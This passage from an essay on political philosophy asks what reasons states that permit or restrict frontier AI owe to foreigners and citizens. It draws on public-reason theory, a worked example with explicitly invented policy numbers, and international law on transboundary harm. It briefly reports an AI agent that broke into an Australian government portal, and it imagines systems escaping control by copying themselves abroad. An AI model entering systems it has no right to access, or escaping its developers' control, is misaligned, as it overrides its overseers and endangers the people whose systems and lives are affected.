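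### Reasons between peoples

Rawls took a middle position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). His theory of international justice applies to peoples, which are organised political societies with their own territory and government, and only indirectly to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) lists the eight principles he thought peoples could reasonably endorse. Under these principles, peoples are equals and parties to the agreements that bind them, and they must keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, honour human rights and help societies that are too burdened to govern themselves decently. Rawls thought officials defending a foreign policy abroad should give reasons that other peoples can share, much as officials at home should give reasons that citizens can share.

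On this view, the American government would have owed Australia an explanation, and Australia's government would have owed one to Australians. Part of this happened. Albanese raised the breach at the United Nations on Australia's behalf. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, his government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, from which Australians could learn what their officials had known and when. This arrangement has a practical advantage, because a government can ask better questions than a pharmacist or a bus driver and is harder to ignore.

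It works badly for the cousin if her own government does not share her worry. If the Australian government wants American data centres and prefers not to bring up extinction, she has nobody to take her question to the US government, though she is in just as much danger. People whose governments punish them for asking questions are worse off still. Rawls could rightly say that such governments fail their own people, but that does not explain why the state that accepted the risk may treat their silence as an answer.

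The president has told officials to remove whatever stands in the way of American dominance in AI, which means dominance over other countries. That weakens another objection the American government might make, that letting a company in California train a model is not foreign policy.

### Being subject to a policy and being affected by it

The most ambitious argument that states owe reasons to foreigners starts from democracy. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that anyone who believes in democracy at home must accept that states have to justify their border controls to foreigners as well as to citizens. The argument is that a democracy must justify its use of coercion to everybody it coerces, and border controls coerce foreigners by means that include police dogs, electric wires and deportation.

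Abizadeh concludes that the group to whom a democracy must justify itself has no fixed boundary in principle. A democracy may be a particular people governing itself, but somebody has to decide who belongs to that people. A vote cannot settle the question, because we would first need to know who may vote. The decision also exercises power over the people it leaves out.

He uses "justify" in a demanding sense. Liberals, as he describes them, ask whether a policy could be justified to each person as free and equal, which a theorist can work out alone. Democrats require that people actually take part in the institutions that decide. Since no institution lets foreigners take part in American immigration policy, he thinks that policy lacks democratic legitimacy. The duty to explain is weaker, since it requires a government to state its reasons to people but not to let them help make the decision.

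His argument relies on the all-subjected principle, under which everyone subject to a rule deserves a say. For him, that means everyone the state coerces. The broader all-affected principle extends this to everyone whose interests the decision affects. He does not reject it, but says he can reach his conclusion about borders without it.

For frontier AI, the choice between these principles determines whether people abroad have a claim against a permitting state. American AI policy does not order the cousin to do anything, so the all-subjected principle gives her no claim. The agent in the Medicare portal took some files but did not coerce anyone in the relevant sense. On the all-affected principle, the cousin does have a claim, because her survival depends on the policy if the catastrophe claim is true. Australians also had an interest in whether American companies could run agents that might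 get into Australian government computers.

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes nearly everybody. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in Brazil may pay more, and if everyone affected in this way got a vote, self-government would end. This is a serious objection to giving them all votes, but a much weaker one to giving them reasons. Each additional voter reduces the influence of the others, whereas a government can publish one explanation that serves readers in Ohio and São Paulo equally well. The principle is therefore more plausible as an account of who should hear the reasons than of who should decide.

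Like the nurse, the cousin only needs a credible claim to be affected by the state's policy, even though a state that denies the catastrophe claim will also deny that its policy affects her.

### Foreseeable effects abroad

Valentini includes foreigners in a different way, by broadening what counts as coercion. On her definition, one agent coerces another, even without a threat, if it restricts the other's freedom in a non-trivial way that it could have foreseen and avoided. She measures the restriction against how free the other would have been if the agent had not intervened.

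A woman who locks her front door owes her flatmate no explanation if she could not have known that the flatmate had forgotten her keys. A chief executive who dismisses half the workforce does owe one, even if the decision was right and saved the company from bankruptcy. Valentini also applies the definition to American and European farm subsidies, which foreseeably force farmers in poor countries to sell their crops for too little. Those farmers can demand a justification even though nobody has threatened them.

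The break-in at the Medicare portal may not count as coercion even on this broad definition. OpenAI could perhaps have foreseen that an agent without the usual safeguards would break into something. But there is no sign that any Australian lost a benefit or an option, and Valentini excludes trivial restrictions, such as being unable to have the last biscuit. OpenAI owed Australians an account for the simpler reason that its agent had entered a system it had no right to enter.

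American policy is a better candidate. A government that leaves laboratories alone can say that it has not intervened, but providing land and money for data centres is much like subsidising farmers. Valentini adds that a system of rules can coerce people even when no single agent does, and that those who sustain the system are then responsible. The laws that protect the laboratories' property and secrets, and the absence of a licensing law, make up such a system. She thinks people who would be freer under a plausible alternative can ask why the system takes the form it does.

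Her account works best for effects that people can already predict. If AI systems built in California put call-centre workers in Manila out of work, those workers easily fit her definition. Death would end the cousin's freedom altogether, but it is doubtful that anyone can foresee a catastrophe that experts cannot agree is possible. To cover it, we would have to extend her definition so that a credible warning counts as enough foresight to require an answer, which seems reasonable.

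Critics may also think the account far too generous. Valentini accepts that even a would-be dictator could ask for a justification of democracy, since he would have more freedom under a dictatorship. She replies that we can owe someone a justification without having treated him unjustly, and that in his case the justification is easy to give. Likewise, a permitting state with a good case can give it to the cousin without conceding that it has treated her unjustly.

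### Export controls and bans

States that restrict AI also make decisions for people who cannot vote in their elections. When the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a programmer in Adelaide could no longer use them, whatever she thought of the danger. If a group of powerful countries banned large training runs, a patient there might wait longer for a treatment that AI could have found.

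Whether such measures coerce foreigners is debatable. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), the political theorist David Miller replied to Abizadeh by distinguishing coercion from prevention. Preventing someone from doing one thing need not undermine her autonomy, and Miller thinks it gives her no democratic claim on the state that prevents her. By this reasoning, the programmer has no such claim, since the directive does not tell her what to do instead. Abizadeh defended his position against Miller in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). In his original article, he had argued that coercion always subjects one person to another's will, however many good options the coerced person has left.

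Some American export rules are coercive even by Miller's standard, because they reach people abroad. A company in Singapore that resells a controlled chip without permission can face American penalties. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people whom it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. On that view, the company may not be owed democratic legitimation, since it can presumably stop trading in the chips. But it could still ask for a reason, which is a much smaller demand. The request would not be odd, since Suttle, in *Equality in Global Commerce*, builds a theory of fairness in international economic law from coercion-based accounts of justice.

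The accounts give different verdicts on what each kind of state owes to outsiders.

| Basis of the duty | Permitting state | Restricting state |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a shared state | Nothing, unless basic rights are at stake | Nothing, unless basic rights are at stake |
| Relations between peoples | Reasons to other governments | Reasons to other governments |
| Coercion in the ordinary sense | Nothing | Reasons to the foreigners it coerces |
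| Foreseeable limits on freedom | Reasons, if a credible warning counts as foresight | Reasons |
| Effects on people's interests | Reasons to everyone with a credible claim to be affected | Reasons to everyone with a credible claim to be affected |

The test of foreseeable limits on freedom treats the two kinds of state differently only if a credible warning doesn't count as foresight. The test of ordinary coercion treats them differently either way. Strangely, it implies that a government may owe foreigners an explanation for keeping a dangerous technology from them, but owes them none for letting the technology endanger them. This is the asymmetry thesis applied to foreigners instead of citizens, and it has the same weakness.

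The other accounts may demand more of states that restrict AI than their leaders expect. Under them, if Britain and France get the global rules they want, they will owe reasons to people in poor countries who were counting on AI to make them richer. Mia Mottley's complaint that small states often get no hearing on rules that affect them applies equally to safety rules.

### Sovereignty

A permitting state can object that a duty to give reasons to people in other countries violates sovereign equality, the principle that no state has authority over another. On this view, if Australians can demand reasons from the US government, Americans no longer govern themselves.

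The objection would succeed against a foreign veto, but a government that explains its policy to Australians and then carries on exactly as before has given up no authority. Equality between states arguably supports a duty to give reasons. If Australia and America are equals, it is hard to see why America may decide what risks both face and then treat Australia's questions as interference. Appealing to American self-government doesn't settle the matter. As Abizadeh argues about borders, this assumes we already know which group is entitled to govern itself on the subject, which is what the outsiders dispute.

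A practical version of the objection deserves more sympathy. The world has almost two hundred states, and their citizens could send any foreign ministry more questions than it could answer individually. The requirement that a warning be credible would remove many of these, and the government could answer most of the rest with one public statement.

### The missing public

The other objection is that people in different countries don't form the kind of public that public reason requires. Rawls looked for shared reasons in the political culture of a democracy, whose citizens argue within the same institutions and already accept that they are free and equal. The people of the world have no common constitution, and many of them reject ideas that an American official would treat as common ground.

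This matters less for some parts of the argument about AI. People in Adelaide, Lagos and Chengdu all want to stay alive, and they can examine the same incidents and experiments. The United Nations set up its scientific panel partly to give every country the same evidence.

The objection is much stronger when a government appeals to the benefits. Staying ahead of China may give the nurse a reason to accept some risk, and may give her cousin one too, since Australia is an American ally, but it gives a teacher in Chengdu none. Faster economic growth in the United States benefits Americans much more than it benefits a farmer in Malawi. On Hansson's view, exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if the whole arrangement works to their advantage, which a permitting state will find harder to show for people abroad than for its own citizens.

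A state that permits frontier AI development probably cannot give every foreigner a sufficient reason to accept its policy, and a state that restricts it probably can't either. If both owed public justification to the whole world, no AI policy would be legitimate. The American nurse can ask her government for reasons she could reasonably accept, because it rules her and acts in her name. Her cousin abroad can ask only what the American government believes about the danger, what evidence it relies on, what precautions it expects of the laboratories, and why it thinks the risk is tolerable for people who will gain little. If the government answers these questions, it has given her what it owes, even if she finds the answers unconvincing.

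## What happens when neither side persuades the other

Suppose the American government answers all of the nurse's questions and listens to her, and each still thinks the other is wrong about AI. Both have been reasonable, and better evidence may take years. In the meantime, the laboratories will either keep training larger models or stop. The government has already fulfilled its duty to explain, so that duty can't settle which. On Gaus's theory, the outcome depends largely on the default.

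### Policies that everyone prefers to no law

Gaus knew that reasonable people would never agree on the best law, so he asked only which laws each of them would rather have than none. Billingham sets out the test in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*. It starts with a citizen's own beliefs and values, corrects her obvious mistakes, and adds any information she could easily have found. Her eligible set is all the laws she would then rank above having no law on the subject. A law is publicly justified if it is in every reasonable citizen's eligible set.

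Lister reproduces an example of Gaus's in which Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris consider laws A, B, C and D. Betty and Doris think C is worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D. All four prefer either A or B to no law, so both are eligible even though people disagree about which is better. They can choose between A and B by voting or by any other reasonable procedure. Gaus also drops a law from the eligible set if everyone prefers some other law to it.

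The test gives every reasonable person a veto and lets them count almost anything against a law. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, counts the coercion a law involves as one of these considerations, so someone who ranks a licensing law above no law has already taken into account that the state will punish companies that break it.

### Three people and four policies

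An example shows how much the default matters. Suppose an accountant, a plumber and the nurse have to choose between four policies for frontier AI: no rule, a requirement that laboratories disclose their safety tests, a licence requirement for training the largest models, or a pause on training larger models. The accountant puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament. The plumber puts it at 3%, the median AI expert's estimate, and the nurse at 12%, the estimate of the most worried quarter of experts.

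They agree about everything else. All the costs and effects that follow are invented. A catastrophe costs 1,000 units. A pause costs 30 and removes 60% of the risk, licensing costs 3 and removes 30%, and disclosure costs 0.2 and removes 10%. The value of a policy to each person is then:

value = probability × share of risk removed × 1,000 − cost

For the plumber, licensing is worth 0.03 × 0.3 × 1,000 − 3 = 6. Each policy has a break-even probability, below which its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

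| Policy | Break-even probability | Accountant (0.38%) | Plumber (3%) | Nurse (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 0.2% | 0.18 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Licensing | 1% | −1.86 | 6 | 33 |
| Pause | 5% | −27.72 | −12 | 42 |

If the default is no rule, only disclosure is eligible. The accountant would rather have no rule than licensing, and that alone defeats licensing, even though the plumber values it twice as much as disclosure and the nurse values it nearly three times as much.

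If the default is a pause, no alternative is eligible, because the nurse ranks the pause first and blocks everything else. The pause continues even though the accountant and the plumber both think it is the worst of the four policies.

Everyone's view of AI is the same in these two cases. In general, anyone who ranks the default first can keep it in place. If the country already had licensing, the plumber could keep it, and if it already had disclosure, the accountant could. A default of having no rule gives way only because nobody ranks it first.

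### What counts as no rule

Gaus makes no law the default because of the presumption of liberty, but it can be hard to say which option counts as no law. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, notes that a majority vote gives the same result however we label the options, whereas we can't apply a unanimity test until we know which option amounts to the state doing nothing. Suppose a state that already punishes assault in public makes it a crime to beat one's wife at home. It now punishes the husband, but it may stop punishing the neighbour who pulls him off her, so it isn't obvious whether the state is doing more or less than before.

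AI raises the same problem because the state already protects the laboratories' secrets. If we ask about licensing separately, the accountant vetoes it. But the nurse may think the law should protect a laboratory's secrets only if officials can inspect its work. Gaus treats two issues as separate only if every reasonable person does, so we must then consider protection and licensing together. The options are protection with licensing, protection without licensing, and no protection. The nurse ranks protection without licensing, which is the current American arrangement, last, and this makes it ineligible. The accountant would presumably accept licences rather than have the laboratories lose all protection, and if the plumber agrees, protection with licensing is the only eligible package.

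A developer who would rather lose the law's protection than apply for a licence could reject this result by vetoing the package, and then nothing would be eligible. Lister infers that the eligible set depends on how we group policies and whose rankings we count as reasonable, and that reasonable people will disagree about both.

He also thinks that anyone who believes coercion needs justifying should want a justification for each extra bit of it. A more coercive law would then be eligible only if everybody preferred it to every less coercive law, as well as to no law. Gaus rejected this stricter test. Suppose licensing costs 1 instead of 3. It is then worth 0.14 to the accountant, so it is eligible on Gaus's test, and the plumber and the nurse can vote it through. On the stricter test it still fails, because disclosure is worth 0.18 to the accountant. The accountant's preference for disclosure,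 by a margin of 0.04, would then decide the policy for everybody.

Deciding who counts as reasonable is just as awkward. Billingham describes a dispute over a law requiring drivers to fit their cars with devices that clean exhaust gas. Becky thinks every reasonable citizen would accept the law after looking at the science. Colin replies that the science is disputed, so some reasonable citizens would think the law's burdens outweigh its benefits. The equivalent dispute about AI is over very low estimates of the risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. At that probability disclosure is worth −0.08, so the eligible set would be empty if even one reasonable person agreed with them. A government that wanted laboratories to publish their safety tests would first have to decide whether such people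 had overlooked something they could easily have found out.

Billingham argues that a state should follow the correct account of public justification even if some citizens believe that its laws are not justified under that account. This seems right but incomplete. A state can't wait until everybody accepts an account before following it, but officials have to apply the account, and when they decide whose estimate of the risk is reasonable, they also decide who has a veto.

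### Leaving the choice to a fair procedure

Lister's own model avoids both vetoes because disagreement rules out reasons, not policies. The accountant, the plumber and the nurse all appeal to reasons the others share: people want to stay alive, and delay has drawbacks. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but that kind of disagreement doesn't disqualify anyone's reasons, so they can settle the matter by a fair procedure, such as a vote.

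In a vote, licensing beats each of the other policies by two to one. The plumber and the nurse prefer it to disclosure and to no rule, and the accountant and the plumber prefer it to a pause. It would win whether the laboratories were currently unregulated or paused.

Neither the accountant nor the nurse gets the policy they wanted. The accountant has to live under a licensing system that he thinks isn't worth having. The nurse estimates that licensing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 8.4%, while a pause would have lowered it to 4.8%. If most voters had agreed with the accountant, she would have got only disclosure, which by her estimate lowers the chance to 10.8%.

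Lister concludes that public justification can be an ideal for political decisions, but can't set a threshold that laws must reach to have authority. The model therefore also gives up something that many people want from public reason. Lister can tell the nurse that the vote was fair, but not that she has sufficient reason to accept the result. Nagel, as Lister describes him, thought there may sometimes be no legitimate solution, and that people then have to choose between an illegitimate government and none.

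This drawback seems worth accepting, since the alternative is to let the most or the least worried person decide for everyone. Lister removes the default from the theory of public reason, but actual procedures still have defaults. If Congress passes nothing, existing law stands, and the Senate's rules usually let 41 of its 100 members block a bill.

### Arguments for each default

People who argue for one default over another are often claiming that some number in the example should be different. Each row below changes only one number.

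| Change | If the default is no rule | If the default is a pause | By majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Disclosure | Pause | Licensing |
| The accountant's estimate falls to 0.12% | No rule | Pause | Licensing |
| A catastrophe costs 10,000 | Licensing | Pause | Pause |
| A pause costs 10 | Disclosure | Pause | Pause |
| A pause costs 40 | Disclosure | Licensing | Licensing |
| A pause removes 50% of the risk | Disclosure | Licensing | Licensing |

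The usual argument for having no rule appeals to liberty and does not depend on any of these numbers. It is most convincing as a tiebreaker. The philosopher David Estlund, whose theory of democracy Lister examines, accepts that nobody has authority over others without some positive case for it. If the reasons for and against a licensing law are evenly balanced, there should be no law. But Gaus's default does much more than break ties, since it lets the accountant's loss of 1.86 outweigh the nurse's gain of 33.

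A defender of liberty can reply that the default is meant to protect people's own judgment, not to weigh one person's losses against another's gains. But the nurse also has to live with somebody else's judgment, so this reply hardly justifies giving AI developers the benefit of every disagreement.

Supporters of a pause tend to argue that a government can lift a pause that has lasted too long, but nobody can correct a policy after extinction. One way to allow for this is to count a catastrophe as a loss of much more than 1,000, since it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If the loss is 10,000, licensing becomes eligible even when the default is no rule, and a majority votes for a pause.

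Irreversibility is also one of the main reasons people give for the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it, which is hard to deny but leaves open what to do. In its strong form, the principle sets a default by forbidding a dangerous activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

Some theorists make precaution more exact with a rule called maximin, which means ignoring probabilities and choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor argument for the pause in the example, which removes only 60% of the risk. In the worst case the catastrophe still happens, and the total loss is 1,030, compared with 1,000 without the pause. Maximin therefore supports having no rule, and would support a pause only if the pause made catastrophe impossible.

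In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects more generally that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. If a state makes companies test new medicines for years, it protects patients from side effects, but other patients die while they wait. The principle seems to give guidance only because people have one danger in mind and overlook the others. A pause on AI would likewise expose people to diseases that AI might have cured.

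Sunstein's objection applies to inaction as much as to regulation, though, so it doesn't support a state that permits development. It shows that governments have to compare the risks on both sides. He also made an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought some special precaution against these was reasonable, as long as people considered its downsides. Disclosure does well by this standard, since publishing safety tests would hardly delay a cure.

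People who do not know how large a risk is have another reason to hold back, because they may soon know more. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new information could change their decision and the delay doesn't lose them too much. In the plumber's case, the pause loses 30 units. At a 3% risk, even a pause that removed all of the risk would only break even, because it would prevent an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units. But if the pause loses only 10 units, the plumber prefers it to licensing even though it removes only 60% of the risk.

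### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who want to stop AI tend to forget the deaths that would occur during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent system might cure. He compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

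His figure allows a rough check of the invented harms. If 1,000 units stand for the deaths of eight billion people, one unit is eight million deaths. The deaths Bostrom counts come to about 62 million a year, or nearly eight units. If AI would have prevented all of them, a pause would do 30 units of harm in a little under four years and 40 in a little over five. At 40, the nurse prefers licensing to a pause, so she no longer blocks licensing. Assuming that AI would prevent all these deaths is very generous to Bostrom's side, because no technology would end all death on the day it arrived.

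Bostrom's simplest model compares how many years people can expect to live. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it is launched successfully, because they stop ageing. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch.

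The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so in Bostrom's second model the risk falls each year as safety research advances. Under this model, the nurse, at 12%, should want to wait only if the research cuts the risk by more than about 16% a year. If it halves the risk every year, she should want to wait a little under two years. The plumber, at 3%, should want to launch at once even at that rate. Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should often wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have less time left.

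In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does leave out a good deal that matters, since it considers only people alive now and gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend this as the correct view all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible one.

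Averages are also a problem for anyone who cares about public reason. Bostrom admits that the best time to launch differs from person to person, so a date that maximises life expectancy for the world's population may be much too early for a healthy woman of 25. She could ask why she should accept a larger chance of dying soon so that older people can live longer, and pointing to the average would not answer her, though there may be a good answer.

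Still, Bostrom's conclusion, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more moderate than the figure of 97% suggests. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after developers first have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. A short pause at that point might achieve most of what a long one would. His paper is therefore a strong argument against a long pause starting now, but it supports a brief one later. It does little to show that the state should have no rules, since a government can't slow a launch at the last moment if it doesn't know which laboratories are close to one.

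### If a rival goes ahead

A pause also does less good if others continue development. In late 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless other countries had to join. These estimates come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want development to stop, so they have no obvious motive to understate what a pause would achieve. Bostrom adds that the work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or to the military if governments exempted it.

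A small amount of this is enough to change the result. If a pause removes 50% of the risk instead of 60%, the nurse values it at 30 and licensing at 33. She and everyone else then prefer licensing, even when the default is a pause. If a pause removes less than 25% of the risk, she prefers no rule to a pause.

The argument from rivalry is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against disclosure or licensing, which need not slow the laboratories much. It also depends on what other governments do. Officials in Washington and Beijing can each say that the other country won't stop, in which case both have a reason to negotiate. A government that rejects an agreement in advance can't simply cite the lack of one as its reason for going ahead.

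These arguments favour different defaults for different kinds of AI policy. If a restriction is burdensome and other countries can get round it, a government has good reason to wait until the restriction's supporters have made their case. The laboratories should have to show why they can't accept a restriction that imposes little burden and is easy to repeal.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

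The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated 22 October 2025, is the best-known proposal to reverse the default. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

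The proposed default is narrower than the pause in the example. The organisers don't oppose AI in general, and they write in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help people flourish. A broad consensus also need not be unanimous, so the nurse alone could not keep the prohibition in place, though a large minority of scientists presumably could.

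The Statement fails Gaus's test if even one reasonable person would rather have no rule, and the accountant may well be such a person. It does much better under a model like Lister's, in which people settle the matter by a fair procedure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with the proposal and only 5% supported the status quo. Advocates commissioned the poll, and people may answer differently once they hear the drawbacks of a ban.

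The Statement is one sentence long and leaves open who would decide that its conditions had been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes what such a prohibition might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also restrict some research and bar anyone from keeping more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips outside monitored buildings. The two countries would be the first members of the council in charge, which seems far from strong public buy-in.

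Developers have already trained several models with more computing power than this limit allows, including one that OpenAI lets anyone download. The researchers set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. A ban on superintelligence could therefore also prohibit much ordinary AI development. The researchers admit that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian government, but they think the alternative is worse.

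Narayanan and Kapoor's principle against limiting freedom because of disputed beliefs would rule out a prohibition like this, though a government that permits development acts on a disputed belief too. Bostrom's objections to international prohibitions are harder to answer. He fears that a ban could become permanent, because there would always be a reason to wait a little longer before lifting it, and that a body strong enough to enforce it everywhere might itself be dangerous.

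If he is right that scientists can learn how to make superintelligence safe only by studying a nearly superintelligent system, a ban on building one may prevent the consensus that would end the ban. The treaty's drafters would presumably reply that scientists should first solve the problem in weaker systems, which they have not yet done. A default of no rule has a similar flaw, since the evidence that would justify a ban might come from the catastrophe itself.

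The signatories have at least said what would change their minds. A state that permits frontier development could do the same by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to stop.

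## Procedures that already make states explain themselves

Governments rarely announce what evidence would change their minds, but they have long accepted weaker duties to explain themselves to one another. These duties come from treaties and court rulings on pollution, food safety, public health and labour law. Some fall on a state that lets a danger continue, and others on a state that restricts something it considers dangerous. Nobody wrote them for AI, and several would not cover it, but they are good evidence of what states will accept from one another when they disagree about a risk.

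### Dangers that cross a border

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain the most detailed rules for states that permit risky activities. The commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law. Its articles cover legal activities that could cause significant harm in another country, such as running a chemical plant on a shared river. Suppose for now that they cover frontier AI, and that the Australian government shares the fears of the nurse's cousin in Adelaide.

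Denying the catastrophe claim would not by itself exempt the American government from the articles. The commission defines risk by what a properly informed observer would think, so an activity can be risky even if the people in charge of it underestimate the danger. Risk includes both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser harm. An activity can also become risky after it has begun. An earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, or scientists may discover a weakness in its materials.

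If such an observer would see a risk in frontier development, the American government would have to require laboratories to get its permission, which it could give only after an assessment of the possible harm abroad. A laboratory could carry out the assessment itself, as companies normally do, but the commission expects the government to choose an authority to check it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The articles leave the contents of the assessment largely to national law, but the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, requires an assessment to set out the assumptions behind its predictions, identify gaps in knowledge and include a non-technical summary. Where appropriate, the assessment must also cover the option of not carrying out the project.

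If the assessment found a significant risk to Australia, the American government would have to tell the Australians and send them the information the finding was based on, including its own analysis. It would have to wait up to six months for their reply before allowing the project. Either government could ask for consultations, in which both would have to look for precautions they could accept. The commission stresses that these talks can't be a formality, but Australia would have no veto. If the talks failed, the United States could still allow the project as long as it took Australia's interests into account.

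During the talks, the two governments would have to weigh, among other things, how valuable the activity is, whether a safer alternative exists, and what standards Australia applies to similar activities at home. Australia would therefore have a weaker case if it let its own companies train large models without rules.

These steps depend on the permitting state's own assessment, so a government that finds no risk has nobody to notify. Under Article 11, a country with reasonable grounds to think that an activity elsewhere endangers it may ask the other government to notify it, and must send a documented explanation of those grounds. The International Law Commission wanted to exclude requests based on no more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the other government still finds that it has no duty to notify, it must reply within a reasonable time with its own documented explanation.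 The worried country can then insist on consultations. During these, it can ask the other government to take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

Article 11 comes very close to the duty to explain. The worried country needs credible grounds rather than proof, much as the German judges required in the black-hole case, and the permitting state can answer without conceding that the danger is real. The suspension goes further than a duty to explain, because it changes the default while the governments talk. If they can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a chair chosen by those two. Both governments would have to consider its report in good faith.

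The articles also require governments to tell the people likely to be affected, at home and abroad, about the activity and its dangers, and to find out what they think. The cousin would be entitled to use American courts on the same terms as the nurse. But only a state can invoke Article 11, so she could not start the exchange of reasons herself if her own government were not worried.

### Whether the articles cover AI

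The articles apply only to harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. The commission added this condition to exclude the effects of one country's monetary or social policies on others. It also wanted the harm to flow from the physical nature of the activity, so a stockpile of weapons falls under the articles because it may explode by accident, not because a government may use the weapons in a war.

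A fire at a data centre would clearly qualify if the smoke crossed a border. An AI catastrophe would much less clearly qualify if a system caused it by copying itself onto foreign computers or helping somebody make a virus. A permitting state could say that the danger lies in software and how people use it. A worried state could reply that a system escaping its developer's control is an accident, just as an explosion is, and that the deaths would be physical harm. The reply is reasonable, but the commission's wording favours the permitting state. Minor incidents such as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal almost certainly fall outside that wording.

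Article 14 lets a government withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but the government must still provide as much information as it can. For frontier AI, the exception could cover a great deal, since the American government treats leadership in AI as a security interest and laboratories guard their methods. The commission's examples of what a government can still provide include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm, which is a large part of what the cousin wants to know.

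The biggest problem is that states have never turned the articles into a treaty. The International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, which would list any agreement based on the articles, lists none. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) again commended the articles to governments, asked for more comments on what form they should take, and postponed the subject to the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

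The articles could still bind states as customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In 2001 the Dutch representative told the General Assembly that the articles reflected custom, the United Nations reported. But delegations were still divided in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, and some preferred agreements for particular industries or regions over a general convention.

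The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has held that customary law requires an environmental assessment when a project may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015 it added that if the assessment confirms such a risk, the state must notify and consult the country in danger where this is necessary to decide on precautions. The duty to answer a worried neighbour with documented reasons, the part most useful to the cousin, has much less legal authority than these duties to assess, notify and consult.

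States also disagreed about what should happen to a government that skips a step. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the last years of the drafting, describes it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first lawyer to lead the drafting, proposed that skipping a step should not by itself give other states a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped this rule but would have let a country seek redress only if harm followed, which would not help if the harm were extinction.

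The 1984 gas leak at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India, gave developing countries a different worry. They did not want to answer for dangers that only a foreign company understood. A country that hosts a data centre for an American laboratory could raise the same objection today, but the American government hardly could, because it has experts and the laboratories have their headquarters on its territory.

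### Restrictions on trade

Since 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded, binding rules have required states to justify trade restrictions they impose because of a health risk. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government must base its health measures on a risk assessment. If another member believes that a measure is holding back its exports and does not follow international standards, it can ask for the reasons, and the government must give them. If scientific evidence is insufficient, the government may act provisionally on what it has, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

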